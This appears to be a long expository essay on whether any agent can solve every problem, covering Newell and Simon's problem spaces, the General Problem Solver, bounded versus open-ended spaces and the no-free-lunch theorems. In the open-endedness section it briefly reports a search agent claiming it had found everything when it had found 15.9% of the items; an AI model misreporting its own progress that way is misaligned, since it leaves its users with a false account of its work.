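# Bounded and Open-Ended Problem Spaces, and Whether Any Agent Can Solve Every Problem

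## What it means to solve every problem

A universal solver would be a person or machine that succeeds on every problem anyone could put to it. People often say that no such thing can exist, and mathematicians and computer scientists have proved several theorems that resemble this claim. Some writers go further and conclude that general intelligence is impossible, or that superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans, including large groups of experts, at virtually all tasks people care about) is impossible or overrated. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on which theorem they mean, because the theorems rule out different things.

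### The basic terms

A *problem* is a task with a standard of success. "Add 17 and 25" is a problem, and the standard is that the answer equals 42. A single case like this is an *instance*. The set of all cases of the same kind, here the addition of any two whole numbers, is a *problem class*. A program that only prints 42 gets this instance right, but it can't add, so it gets almost every other instance in the class wrong.

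A *solver* is any procedure, person or machine that receives problems and returns answers. An *agent* is a solver that acts over time and whose actions affect what it meets next. A pocket calculator is only a solver, while a chess player is also an agent because each of her moves changes the positions she will face later. An agent's *environment* is whatever it interacts with. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a task for an agent as a pair (E, U). E is the environment, a rule that gives the probability of each next observation based on everything that has happened so far, and U is a function that scores the whole history of the interaction.

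A quantity or an answer is *computable* if some computer program could work it out given unlimited time and memory, even if the calculation would outlast the sun. A *prior* is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to hypotheses before it sees any data. Someone who picks a coin off the street and someone who buys one in a magic shop can both see it land heads three times and reasonably draw different conclusions about whether it is fair, because they started from different priors.

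### Problem spaces and the Tower of Hanoi

The standard picture of problem solving comes from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research. In their account, stating a problem means supplying a test for solutions and a generator that produces candidates, and solving it means generating a candidate that passes the test (Newell and Simon 1976). Having the test does not guarantee a way to find a solution. For example, every chess player can recognise checkmate, but none has a procedure that produces only winning moves.

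The generator works inside a *problem space*, which consists of the possible situations (states), the moves between them, and the test for success. Anderson (1993) explains that a move consists of the conditions that must be true before it applies and the changes it makes.

The Tower of Hanoi is a small puzzle that shows all of this. Three discs of different sizes start in a pile on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the goal is to move the whole pile to a target peg. The player moves one disc at a time, always from the top of a pile, and may never put a disc on a smaller one. Each disc can be on any of the three pegs, and the size rule allows only one order on each peg, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. At the start there are two legal moves, because only the smallest disc is free and it can go to either empty peg. The test for success is whether all three discs are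 on the target peg.

The shortest solution takes seven moves. Call the pegs A, B and C, with the pile on A and the target at C. The large disc has to reach C, and it can move there directly only when the other two discs are both on B. Getting them there takes three moves: small to C, medium to B, small to B. The large disc then moves to C, and three more moves bring the others across: small to A, medium to C, small to C. Neither set of three can be shortened, because the small disc has to come off the medium one before the medium one can move, and then go back on top. The same reasoning gives 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs.

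Everything in this puzzle is fixed before play begins, which is not true of every problem people face. Still, even small spaces can be hard. Simon and Newell (1971), in *Human Problem Solving*, note that the four-disc version has only 81 states but gives adults some trouble, and that most people find the five-disc version, with 243 states, very difficult.

Large spaces can also be easy. Take the puzzle DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. There are 362,880 ways to assign the other nine digits, and trying them at five a minute would take weeks. Many people finish in ten minutes or less. The right-hand column reads 5 + 5, so T must be 0 with 1 to carry, and each letter found this way narrows down the next. The puzzle has structure, and the structure tells the solver where to look. A combination safe is the opposite case. Its maker wants a space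 in which a failed try reveals nothing about the remaining combinations, so that a thief can do no better than go through them all. (Real safes fall short of this, as Simon and Newell remark, and skilled safecrackers know it.)

### The General Problem Solver

Newell and Simon, with the programmer J. C. Shaw, also tried to build a general solver. They started work on the General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957 and presented it in *Report on a general problem-solving program* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959). *Paradigms of Artificial Intelligence Programming* (Norvig, 1992) describes the vision as a single program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description of it. The Logic Theorist, an earlier program by the same three, proved theorems using methods specific to logic, whereas GPS kept its method of solving separate from the facts about any particular task. *In Pursuit of Mind* (Laird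 and Rosenbloom, 1992) quotes Newell's explanation that this separation made GPS the first program with any pretensions to generality.

The method was *means-ends analysis*. The program compared the current state with the goal, picked the most important difference and chose a move that would reduce it. If that move was not yet legal, making it legal became a new goal, which the program approached in the same way. These steps are not specific to any one puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the most important difference is that the large disc is on the wrong peg. It cannot legally move while the other discs are in the way, so clearing them becomes the new goal, and that requires moving the small disc off the medium one.

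The difficulty was in supplying the "suitable description". *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) lists what one version of the program contained. The general core took up about 4,700 words of computer memory and dealt only with abstract "objects" and "operators". For each new kind of task, a programmer had to write a further part by hand: a list of legal moves, the differences that mattered and their order of importance, a table matching differences to the moves that reduce them, and routines for comparing one state with another. That version had two finished parts of this kind. The one for symbolic logic took another 2,100 words, and the one for Missionaries and Cannibals, a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, took 900. The puzzle also needed its own routine for making moves, because the format used for logic did not suit boat crossings.

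So a person had done a fair share of the thinking before the program started. Laird and Rosenbloom count this among the weaknesses of GPS and add that the program never dealt with the choice of problem space. Simon and Newell give an example of how much that choice can matter. A tennis club has 109 entrants for a knockout tournament and wants to pair them so that they play as few matches as possible. Searching through all the possible draws is hopeless, but the club doesn't need to search if it considers how many players must be eliminated. Every match eliminates exactly one player, and 108 players have to go, so any draw takes 108 matches.

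Simon and Newell argue, reasonably, that real problem solving continues after somebody has chosen the space, since people who have just solved one chess problem already have the right space for the next one and still don't find it trivial. But they admit that they have only fragmentary answers to how people construct a space for an unfamiliar task. GPS was therefore general only over problems that people had already turned into states, moves and tests, and it failed even on some of those when the number of possible paths grew too large.

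### Four claims in one sentence

A more powerful GPS might have done better on both counts. The saying that no agent can solve every problem is supposed to hold however good the solver gets, and it can mean at least four things, each of which somebody has proved under stated conditions:

- No solver beats the others on average, when every possible problem counts equally.
- Every solver fails on some problem.
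- Some problem class defeats every solver.
- Some problems have a solution that costs too much to reach.

A combination lock illustrates the claim about averages. A four-digit code has 10,000 possibilities. Suppose one thief counts up from 0000 and another tries birthdays first. If every code is equally likely and neither thief repeats a try, both need 5,000.5 tries on average, as does anyone using any other order. Newell and Simon made the general point that where solutions lie at random, no solver can be more intelligent than another, only luckier. People do choose their birthdays as codes, so the second thief will probably do better against real owners, but the claim concerns only the average over all codes.

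"Every solver fails on some problem" and "some problem class defeats every solver" sound similar, but "every" and "some" appear in the opposite order. An example with a few ordinary keys shows how the order changes the meaning.

| | Lock 1 | Lock 2 | Lock 3 | Lock 4 (welded shut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key A | opens | fails | fails | fails |
| Key B | fails | opens | fails | fails |
| Key C | fails | fails | opens | fails |

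Cover the last column for a moment. Every key fails on some lock, since each row has a "fails" in it. Yet no lock defeats every key, since each column has an "opens". Now uncover lock 4. Its column contains nothing but "fails", so here is a lock that no key opens. Writing S for a solver and P for a problem class, with ∀ for "every" and ∃ for "some", the two claims are:

- ∀S ∃P: S fails on P.
- ∃P ∀S: S fails on P.

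If some problem class has no solver, then every solver fails on at least one class. The converse does not hold. Showing that every solver fails on some class leaves open the possibility that every class has a solver, because different solvers may fail on different classes.

Each lock in this picture must stand for a class of problems rather than a single instance. For any one yes-or-no question, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" is right, even if nobody knows which. Likewise, for any finite set of questions, some program stores all the right answers. So a class that defeats every solver must contain infinitely many instances. Solvers can also be combined. If a ring holding keys A, B and C counts as a single solver, that solver opens locks 1 to 3. A proof that every solver fails somewhere must therefore cover the ring as well as the separate keys.

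A problem can have a known solution that takes too long to carry out. The method for solving the Tower of Hanoi with 64 discs fits in a few lines, but it takes 2⁶⁴ − 1 moves, or about 585 billion years at one move per second.

### What counts as solving

The word "solve" is also ambiguous. In its strictest sense it means *always right*, so the solver must return a correct answer to every instance in the class. Under this standard, a solver's score is its worst result on any task. Majumdar objects that such a score is useless for grading general ability, because adding one hostile task to the collection lowers the score to the result on that task, however well the solver does on the others. That seems right for comparing broadly capable systems, but someone who wants a program to check the safety of bridges may still care about the worst case.

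A looser sense of solving every problem is being *right more often than chance*. This definition requires specifying how often each kind of problem occurs. Majumdar measures an agent by its expected score on a task drawn from a stated distribution, or by the score it reaches on all but a small fraction of tasks. The definition also needs a baseline for chance, because if nine answers in ten are "no", a program that always prints "no" is right 90% of the time without using any information about the individual cases.

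Another standard is being *right eventually*, which allows the solver to change its answer as long as it eventually settles on the correct one. For example, to determine whether the decimal digits of pi contain a run of a hundred sevens, a solver can start with "no", compute digit after digit, and switch to "yes" if the run appears. It will settle on the correct answer after at most one change. But if the correct answer is "no", a solver using this method can never announce that it has finished. Whether that counts as solving the problem depends on what the answer is for.

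Finally, a solver may have to be *right within a budget*. Majumdar's budget covers computation, memory, the number of examples, elapsed time and the use of outside tools. Newell and Simon thought intelligence was needed only because of such limits, since a solver with unlimited resources could try everything. A budget can be combined with any of the other standards, so a solver might be required to give an answer that is always right within an hour, or one that is usually right within a second.

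These senses differ even when failures are rare. A solver that failed on one problem in a billion would not always be right, and its failures would support the claim that every solver fails on some problem, but it could still be more capable than anyone alive.

The choice of problem class matters just as much. Majumdar argues that defining general AI as a system that can solve any problem is either impossible or empty. If the class of problems is wide enough, it includes questions that no program can answer in every case. If the class is narrow enough for a program to solve every problem in it, the restriction supplies all the definition's content and the word "universal" adds nothing. The first objection holds when "solve" means always being right, but the second goes too far. The method for the Tower of Hanoi works for any number of discs, so it is universal over an infinite class, and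 naming that class specifies the achievement without making it empty.

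## Bounded and open-ended problem spaces

The Tower of Hanoi is a *bounded* problem space. Its situations, moves and test of success are fixed before anyone starts, and a person who has learned the method has nothing left to learn about it. An *open-ended* problem space keeps producing new problems, or rewards new knowledge without end. People who doubt that general intelligence is possible often say that the real world is open-ended. It is hard to judge what would follow from that, because they may mean that the world lacks any one of four properties:

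- The space is finite.
- Its states and moves are known in advance, so someone could write down the full list, or a rule that generates it, before starting.
- Success can be checked.
- Knowledge runs out, meaning that past some point learning more does not improve results.

A problem can have some of these properties without the others. Adding whole numbers has all of them except the first, since there are infinitely many sums. A couple choosing a baby's name from a list of twenty have a finite space and know every option, but there is no procedure for checking whether they chose well.

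Recent AI papers use "open-ended" and related terms for different properties. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) contrasts open-ended innovation with closed-ended intelligence, where the task, vocabulary, objective and method of checking are fixed in advance. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) calls a task open-ended if no single criterion captures success, unlike tasks in mathematics or programming, where a reference answer or a test can determine success. *Forage V2* (2026) deals with "open-world" tasks, in which nobody tells the agent what counts as finished. In earlier tests on a government archive and a collection of historical publications, a single agent reported that it had found everything when it had found 15.9% of the items. Even a finite, unchanging collection can be open-world for an agent that doesn't know how many items it contains.

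### Small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage addressed a version of this problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972). He worked out how a consistent person would choose under uncertainty, then asked how much of life the theory could cover. Someone who took the proverb "look before you leap" to its extreme would list every possible state of the world and every policy for the rest of her life, and pick one policy now. Savage thought this ridiculous, because no human being could come close to doing it, even for a picnic or a game of chess. Instead, people cross bridges when they come to them. They limit their attention to a *small world*, one simple enough that they can look before they leap within it.

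Savage's small world groups the states of the full world and treats each group as a single state. In his example, a man called Jones can buy a sedan for a thousand dollars, buy a convertible for the same price, or keep the money. The convertible is worth having only if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would buy neither car if he expected illness in the family. The simplest analysis leaves out these details and treats the three outcomes as certain, though each is really a gamble. Savage admitted that he could not formulate criteria for selecting a good small world and thought the selection might be a matter of judgement and experience.

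The economist Ken Binmore, in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017), complains that later economists forgot this restriction and applied the theory everywhere. He offers science as the clearest large world, since nobody can guess which states future theories will need. Newton, for example, can't be blamed for failing to consider that speeds near the speed of light don't add in the ordinary way. Binmore also writes that a game is a small world almost by definition, which is hard to reconcile with Savage's remark about chess. Savage's idea of a small world requires that every state be fixed in advance and that the agent be able to examine them all. Chess meets only the first condition, because its rules fix every state but no player can examine them all.

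### Ill-structured and wicked problems

Herbert Simon (1973) took up the same difficulty from the perspective of AI in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, where he lists what people have expected of a well-structured problem. It should have a definite test for solutions and a mechanical way to apply it. Some problem space should be able to represent all the states, all the moves and anything the solver might learn on the way. If the solver acts on the outside world, the space must also reflect the laws of nature with complete accuracy. All of this must take only a practicable amount of computation.

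Almost no problem fully meets Simon's criteria for being well structured. In chess the best move exists in principle, but a player has to rely on a rough evaluation of positions, which can be wrong. Proving a theorem in formal logic also falls short. A machine can check the proof, but a mathematician who is stuck may switch to a different representation or borrow the plan of another proof, and the problem statement didn't list those resources. Simon concludes that it is hardly an exaggeration to say that well-structured problems exist only after somebody has prepared them for a solver.

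Simon thought a machine could handle ill-structured problems too. An architect designing a house, for example, starts with no definite test of success and no list of possible materials (Simon's own list includes ice and camel's hides). But "house" brings to mind a floor plan and a structure, the structure brings to mind utilities, and the heating system brings to mind a requirement to keep the rooms at 70 degrees when it is 5 below zero outside. At any given moment, she is working on a small, well-structured problem. Simon proposed that a program could do the same, without any new kind of mechanism, by alternating between a solver of the General Problem Solver type and a large memory that keeps adding constraints and options. In *The Structure of Ill-Structured (and Well-Structured) Problems Revisited*, Reed (2016) reviewed this claim after four decades of further research and supported it,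 but added that the same principles apply differently as problems lose structure.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, professors of design and city planning at Berkeley, were much more pessimistic than Simon. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, published the same year as his paper (1973), they argued that the search for a scientific basis for social policy is bound to fail, because science deals with "tame" problems and policy problems are "wicked". Nobody can describe a wicked problem definitively, and a society whose members want different things has no undisputed public good.

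The two papers conflict less than they seem to. Simon's architect lacks information that she can find in her memory, in a handbook or on the building site. Suppose instead that a city has to decide where to put a motorway. Commuters want a short journey, residents along the route want to keep their homes, and nobody can work out from better traffic data how to weigh one against the other. If a problem is a task with a standard of success, the commuters and the residents pose different problems. A far more intelligent planner might find a route that both groups prefer to the current plan. But where their standards still conflict, there is no right answer for the planner to find, so wicked problems are weak evidence about the limits of intelligence.

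### Novelty that an observer can learn from

None of these older writers gave a definition precise enough to prove anything with. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer one. They were working at Google DeepMind, and they call a system open-ended if an observer finds the things it produces both novel and learnable. These products can be scientific papers, inventions, game strategies or anything else that arrives in sequence. Write L(t, T) for the observer's expected error in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The two conditions are:

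- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with L(t, T′) > L(t, T).
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, L(t′, T) < L(t, T).

So something harder to predict always lies further ahead, and seeing more of the past always helps.

Even a simple random walk is both novel and learnable. Someone on an endless road flips a coin repeatedly, stepping one metre east for heads and one metre west for tails. The best prediction of any later position is the current one, and the expected squared error equals the number of flips in between. After flip 100, this error is 10 for the position at flip 110 and 100 for the position at flip 200, so the walk is novel. Waiting until flip 105 reduces the error for flip 110 from 10 to 5, so the walk is also learnable.

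Random noise on a television screen fails the test. Once the viewer has worked out that all patterns are equally likely, no later picture is harder to predict than any other. If somebody keeps switching to unrelated random channels, the surprises return, but earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one.

Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but could learn nothing from them, a student of aerospace engineering would find them novel and learnable, and an alien who already knew all of aerospace would find nothing new. Their main real example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Each stage of its training yielded strategies that experts did not expect and could learn from, so it was open-ended for them. An oracle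 that already played perfectly would never see anything novel in such a program. The judgment also depends on the observer's time horizon. AdA, an agent that learned tasks in a simulated 3D world, kept showing new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty levelled off.

Hughes and colleagues argue that an artificial superhuman intelligence must be capable of open-ended invention, because humans build up knowledge and technology this way and such a system would by definition surpass all humans at a wide range of tasks. A fixed stock of human data is unlikely to supply this ability, they argue, because people seldom record how their ideas developed and because an inventor has to keep adjusting to what it has already produced. They therefore expect the fastest route to superhuman intelligence to be systems that form hypotheses, test them and build on the results, as scientists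 do.

This argument is persuasive about science, but "essential" seems too strong. A machine could outdo every surgeon, lawyer and translator at their present work and then stop improving. Whether it would count as superhuman intelligence depends on whether the range of tasks includes making discoveries without end. Defining open-endedness relative to an observer also creates a problem. If a machine's discoveries became too difficult for people to follow, they would no longer be learnable, and the machine would stop being open-ended for human observers just as it pulled furthest ahead of them. Hughes and colleagues accept this consequence. They treat it as a reason to build systems that people can keep up with, and allow that a system might still be open-ended with itself as the observer.

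### Knowledge that keeps paying

Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that novelty and learnability do not require improvement. An agent could keep producing novel, learnable strategies without acquiring any information that helps it do better. The coin-flipping walker is an extreme case, because his positions remain novel and learnable forever, but an observer gains only more recent information about where he is.

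Zhu and Van Roy ask instead how much an agent needs to know in order to do well. They work with *bandits*, which are repeated choices among options with unknown payoffs. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits".) In each round the agent picks an option and receives a reward, usually with some random noise. The *bit-equivalent* of a level of reward is the least information about the payoffs that would let an agent choose well enough to earn that much on average. In symbols,

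B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) among all ways of choosing A with expected reward of at least ρ.

Here θ is the unknown payoffs and A is the agent's choice. Their mutual information, I(θ; A), measures how closely the choice tracks the payoffs, and is zero if the choice is independent of them. It is measured in *nats*, each about 1.44 bits. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over the first T rounds, grows at least in proportion to T.

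Choosing among ten slot machines is a bounded problem. The agent only needs to know which machine to play, and naming one out of ten takes at most log 10 nats, or about 2.3. It may well learn more than that. If a payoff is an exact number with no noise, a single pull reveals infinitely many decimal places, which is an infinite amount of information. But the extra digits are useful only to the extent that they help the agent pick a machine.

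An infinite row of machines is bounded in nearly the same way if the payoffs are independent draws from one distribution. Untried machines all look alike, so after T rounds an agent knows something about at most T machines, and identifying the best of those takes at most log T nats. This limit is 6.9 nats after a thousand rounds and 13.8 after a million. Doubling the number of rounds raises it by only 0.7 nats, so it grows far more slowly than T.

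The environment that does qualify is Zhu and Van Roy's *insatiable linear bandit*. It works like an endless row of switches. In each round the agent turns on any finite number of them and receives the sum of their values, plus noise. The values are independent draws from a bell curve with mean −1 and standard deviation 1, so turning on an unknown switch lowers the reward by one unit on average, but about 16% of switches have a positive value. An agent that knew the first m switches would turn on only the good ones and expect to receive about 0.083m per round. Learning twelve more switches therefore adds about one unit to the expected reward in every later round, and there are always more to learn. The agent can use everything it has learned about the switches at once, whereas it can play only one slot machine at a time and has no use for knowing the second-best machine once it has found the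 best. Zhu and Van Roy prove that each unit of expected reward requires at least 2 nats of information.

The agent still has to limit how many switches it considers at once. Thompson sampling, a standard method, draws a plausible set of values from the agent's current beliefs and acts as if they were true. Any draw makes infinitely many untested switches look good, so the method never produces a legal action. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can act, but its bit-equivalent can never exceed 100 log 2, or about 69 nats. The method that works divides time into stretches, each twice as long as the one before, and considers a number of switches proportional to the length of the current stretch. Its total reward grows as T², so its average reward and its bit-equivalent grow in proportion to T. Zhu and Van Roy also prove that no agent's bit-equivalent can grow faster than that,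 apart from a constant factor.

In this example, the rules of the switches fit into a paragraph and the reward is a number, so a space can have known moves and measurable results even when there is always more to learn about it. No agent can "solve" this bandit by finding the best action, because there isn't one. Yet a short algorithm keeps improving forever, at a rate no other agent can beat by more than a constant factor, so it would be odd to count its never finishing as a failure.

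The definition can count an environment as open-ended even when an agent has almost nothing left to gain. In a variant where the reward always lies between 0 and 1, the environment is still open-ended, although an agent that learns one switch per round closes the gap to a perfect score exponentially fast. Each tenfold cut in the gap adds 4.6 nats to the proven minimum of information. An agent scoring 0.999 would therefore still be in an open-ended environment, though it could gain at most another 0.001. The definition also covers only bandits, in which actions don't affect which options come next and the payoffs don't change. Zhu and Van Roy say the next step is to extend it to richer environments, so applying their idea to chess or business requires some adaptation.

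### Five test cases

The table classifies five activities by the four properties. "Proving theorems" means proving them in one fixed formal system, with its axioms and rules written down.

| | Finite | States and moves known in advance | Success can be checked | Knowledge runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | Yes | Yes | Yes for a win, only in principle for a best move | Yes, in principle |
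| Adding two integers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, quickly |
| Proving theorems | No | Yes | Yes | Only if time is free |
| Running a company | No clear limit | No | In part | Apparently not |
| Biological evolution | Finite if genomes have a maximum length | No | No outside test | Not on any timescale so far |

Chess becomes a bandit if one follows Savage and treats a whole policy as a single decision. Each option is then a complete plan, specifying a reply to every position, and the reward is the result against a given opponent. A toy game with 100 positions and 30 moves in each has 30¹⁰⁰ plans, so its bit-equivalent can't exceed 100 × log 30, or about 340 nats. Real chess has many more positions, but the rules against endless games keep the number of plans finite, so chess is bounded. This upper limit is a poor guide to how much a player has left to learn, because a good plan can avoid most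 positions and perfect results may therefore need far less information.

A problem space can have infinitely many instances and still be bounded, as addition is. A child who has learned to carry can do sums of any length, and an observer who knows the method can predict every answer, so the answers are never novel.

Whether theorem proving is bounded or open-ended depends on how much time is available. A program can list all possible proofs in order of length and check each one. If a statement has a proof, this program will eventually find it without learning anything, so knowledge is unnecessary with unlimited time. With limited time, every useful lemma shortens later searches, and nobody knows of a point at which new lemmas stop helping. In Hughes and colleagues' informal example of open-endedness, a student reads another laboratory's papers and finds the later ones ever more surprising,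 but easier to follow after reading the earlier ones. The example would also fit papers from a mathematics department well.

A company differs from all three because its moves are not known in advance. Nobody could have listed today's products a century ago. Its accountants can measure this year's profit, but they can't check whether another strategy would have earned more. It also never stops needing information, but the same is true of a shop that sells coats in ten colours and has to find out each year which colour is in fashion. Each year's decision takes no more than 2.3 nats, and last year's answer is useless. Hughes and colleagues make a similar point about agents that never stop learning but only cycle through the same few strategies. A company that builds each product on what it learned from the last one is closer to the switches.

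Biological evolution is many people's first example of an open-ended process, and it is the hardest of the five to fit to a definition. Many systems adapt by changing settings within a fixed space, but *A Matter of Time* (2026) points out that living things often change the space itself by acquiring new senses or new ways of acting. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) describes a scheme by Banzhaf and colleagues that grades such changes by how they affect a scientist's model. A longer beak is a *variation* if the model already includes beak length. An *innovation* requires the scientist to change the model, and a *transformation* requires her to change the terms she uses to write models. Under this scheme, an open-ended system keeps producing innovations and transformations.

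Open-endedness is hard to measure. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025) reports an objection by Stepney and Hickinbotham that truly open-ended behaviour will move outside any measure chosen beforehand. The objection has some force against Hughes and colleagues, whose observer must choose the measure of error before knowing anything about the system. Zhu and Van Roy's definition has a different problem. It needs a fixed rule for rewards, but what counts as fit in evolution changes as other organisms evolve.

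Even evolution may have a finite limit. If genomes can't exceed some length, the number of possible genomes is finite, and evolution must eventually run out of new ones. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) therefore calls evolution "effectively open-ended" on geological timescales, because there are so many possible organisms that new ones should keep appearing. This claim depends on the size of the space relative to the time available, so it would hold even if the space were finite.

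## The no-free-lunch theorems

A *no-free-lunch theorem* states that all solvers perform equally well when their performance is averaged over every possible problem of a given form. David Wolpert published one about learning from examples in 1996, and Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved a similar one for search in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. Even when a finite space is too large to search in full, where a solver looks first makes no difference on average over every possible problem. If one search method does better than another on some problems, it does worse by the same total amount on the rest. These theorems depend on conditions that popular accounts often leave out.

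### Searching three boxes

Suppose each of three boxes, A, B and C, either contains a coin or is empty. A searcher opens them one at a time and wants to find a coin as early as possible. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill the boxes, and each is a separate problem. Alice always opens the boxes in the order A, B, C, and Bob in the order C, A, B. The table shows the step at which each searcher first finds a coin.

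| Boxes with a coin | Alice (A, B, C) | Bob (C, A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Never | Never |
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 2 |
| A and C | 1 | 1 |
| B and C | 2 | 1 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 1 |

Alice is faster in three rows, by one step each. Bob is faster in two rows, by two steps in one and one step in the other, so neither is ahead overall. Each finds the first coin at step one in four rows, at step two in two rows, and at step three in one row, and finds no coin in the remaining row. Any other search order gives the same counts.

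A cleverer searcher might choose each box based on what she has already found. Say she opens B first, then A if B held a coin and C if it was empty. Her first two boxes can be coin-coin, coin-empty, empty-coin or empty-empty, and each result occurs in two of the eight cases. Alice and Bob also get each result in two cases, so on average she does no better than they do.

Wolpert and Macready's theorem extends this to any finite number of points n and any finite number of possible values k. A problem is a function f that gives each point a value, and there are kⁿ such functions. A search algorithm a is a rule that takes the points and values seen so far and picks a new point. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

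Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂),

where both sums run over all kⁿ functions. Here m is the number of points the algorithm has queried, d is some particular sequence of m values, and P(d | f, m, a) is the probability that algorithm a sees exactly that sequence when it searches f. If the algorithm uses no randomness, this probability is always 0 or 1, so each side just counts the functions on which the algorithm sees d.

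The proof starts with any algorithm that uses no randomness and any sequence of m values. The algorithm always starts at the same point, because it has no information yet, so f must have the first value there to produce the sequence. The second point depends only on the first value, so it is fixed too, and f must have the second value there. Continuing in this way fixes f at m different points. The values at the other n − m points can be anything, so exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions produce the sequence, whichever algorithm is used. With three boxes and two steps, this number is 2¹ = 2, as above. A randomised algorithm amounts to choosing one of these algorithms at random, so the result holds for it as well.

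Since every sequence of values turns up equally often, any score that depends only on the sequence has the same average for all algorithms. Two such scores are the best value found so far and the number of queries needed to find a solution. According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if r of the n points are solutions, every algorithm needs an average of (n + 1)/(r + 1) queries to find one. With n = 10,000 and r = 1, this gives the two lock thieves' average of 5,000.5 tries.

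### What the search theorem assumes

Requiring finitely many points and values is a minor restriction, since a digital computer can represent only finitely many of either. The ban on repeated queries matters more, because a searcher who kept reopening box A would do worse than Alice, and many practical algorithms revisit points. Wolpert and Macready deal with this by counting only distinct queries. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem's conditions fail once revisits count.

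The algorithm must also be a *black-box* searcher, which learns about the problem only by querying points. Wolpert and Macready exclude branch and bound, a standard method that calculates how good any completion of a partial solution could be. A person who solves DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT by reasoning about the columns isn't a black-box searcher either, because she uses the statement of the problem as well as the results of her guesses.

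The theorem's measure of performance excludes computing time, so an algorithm that computes for a week before each query ranks equal to one that picks its next point in a millisecond.

Finally, the average gives every function the same weight. Most of the argument about the theorem is about this condition.

### The theorem for learning

A learner usually receives labeled examples rather than choosing them, and has to predict the labels of new cases. Suppose an island has five kinds of mushroom, each either edible or poisonous, and a castaway has tested three. The other two can be edible or poisonous in 2 × 2 = 4 ways. The fourth kind is edible in two of these and poisonous in the other two, even if all three kinds she tested were edible.

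Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, state the general result. After a learner has seen the labels of m of n points, with k possible labels, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. For any unseen point, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of those functions give each label. Any prediction for that point is therefore right for one in k of these functions and wrong for the rest.

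In their example, the points and labels are both the numbers 0 to 18, and the learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they are split equally among the 19 possible answers for 0, with about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess that every number goes to itself, so that 0 goes to 0. But the function that takes x to the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits, and it sends 0 to 9. This function looks contrived, but the three observations are no evidence against it.

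So a learner whose prior treats all functions as equally likely learns nothing about unseen cases. To do better than chance, it needs an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it favour some conclusions over others that fit the same data. Ebtekar and colleagues show that trying to learn a good bias from earlier problems raises the same difficulty, because the same count applies to sequences of problems. If all sequences are equally likely, the functions in the first hundred problems give no information about the function in the next.

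According to the website *No Free Lunch Theorems*, Wolpert's 1996 version of the learning theorem assumes that the data contain no noise, that a learner is scored by its share of wrong labels, and that only cases outside the training data count. If the cases already seen also counted, a learner could gain by remembering them. The scoring rule matters too. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the penalty is the squared distance between guess and label. A learner that always guesses 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 every time, while one that guesses 0 or 1 gets a penalty of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5 over all functions. The first learner does better, although it has no more information about the unseen cases.

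### Sets closed under permutation

The no-free-lunch result also holds for some sets that don't include every function. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that all algorithms have the same average performance over a set of functions, with each function counted equally, if and only if the set is *closed under permutation*. This means that shuffling the values of any function in the set among the points always gives a function that is also in the set.

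Three cases have exactly one coin. Moving the coin to another box gives another of these cases, so the set is closed under shuffling, and Alice and Bob both need two steps on average. If box C never holds the coin, the remaining two cases don't form a closed set, because a shuffle can put the coin in C. Alice then needs 1.5 steps on average and Bob needs 2.5.

Few sets are closed. Shuffling doesn't change the number of coins, so a closed set that contains one arrangement with two coins must contain every arrangement with two coins. Three boxes give four families of arrangements, with zero, one, two and three coins, and a closed set contains either all or none of each family. So 2⁴ − 1 = 15 of the 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty sets are closed. With four boxes, 31 of 65,535 are closed, and with eight boxes, fewer than one in 10⁷⁴ are. Igel and Toussaint (2003) derived the general formula for these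 counts in *On classes of functions for which No Free Lunch results hold*.

People don't choose problems by drawing a set at random, so the count alone doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies in practice. In *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, McDermott (2019) reports an objection by Whitley and Watson that any particular set of problems is extremely improbable by this measure, including the sets people work on.

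Igel and Toussaint have a better argument, based on steepness. On a real map that gives the altitude at points a hundred metres apart, neighbouring points never differ by the full range from the sea to the highest summit. Shuffling the altitudes can put the summit next to the beach, so the set of realistic maps is not closed under shuffling. The same is true of any set of problems in which neighbouring points can't differ by the largest amount found anywhere in the set. McDermott adds that other researchers have shown that the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of cities, is not closed either.

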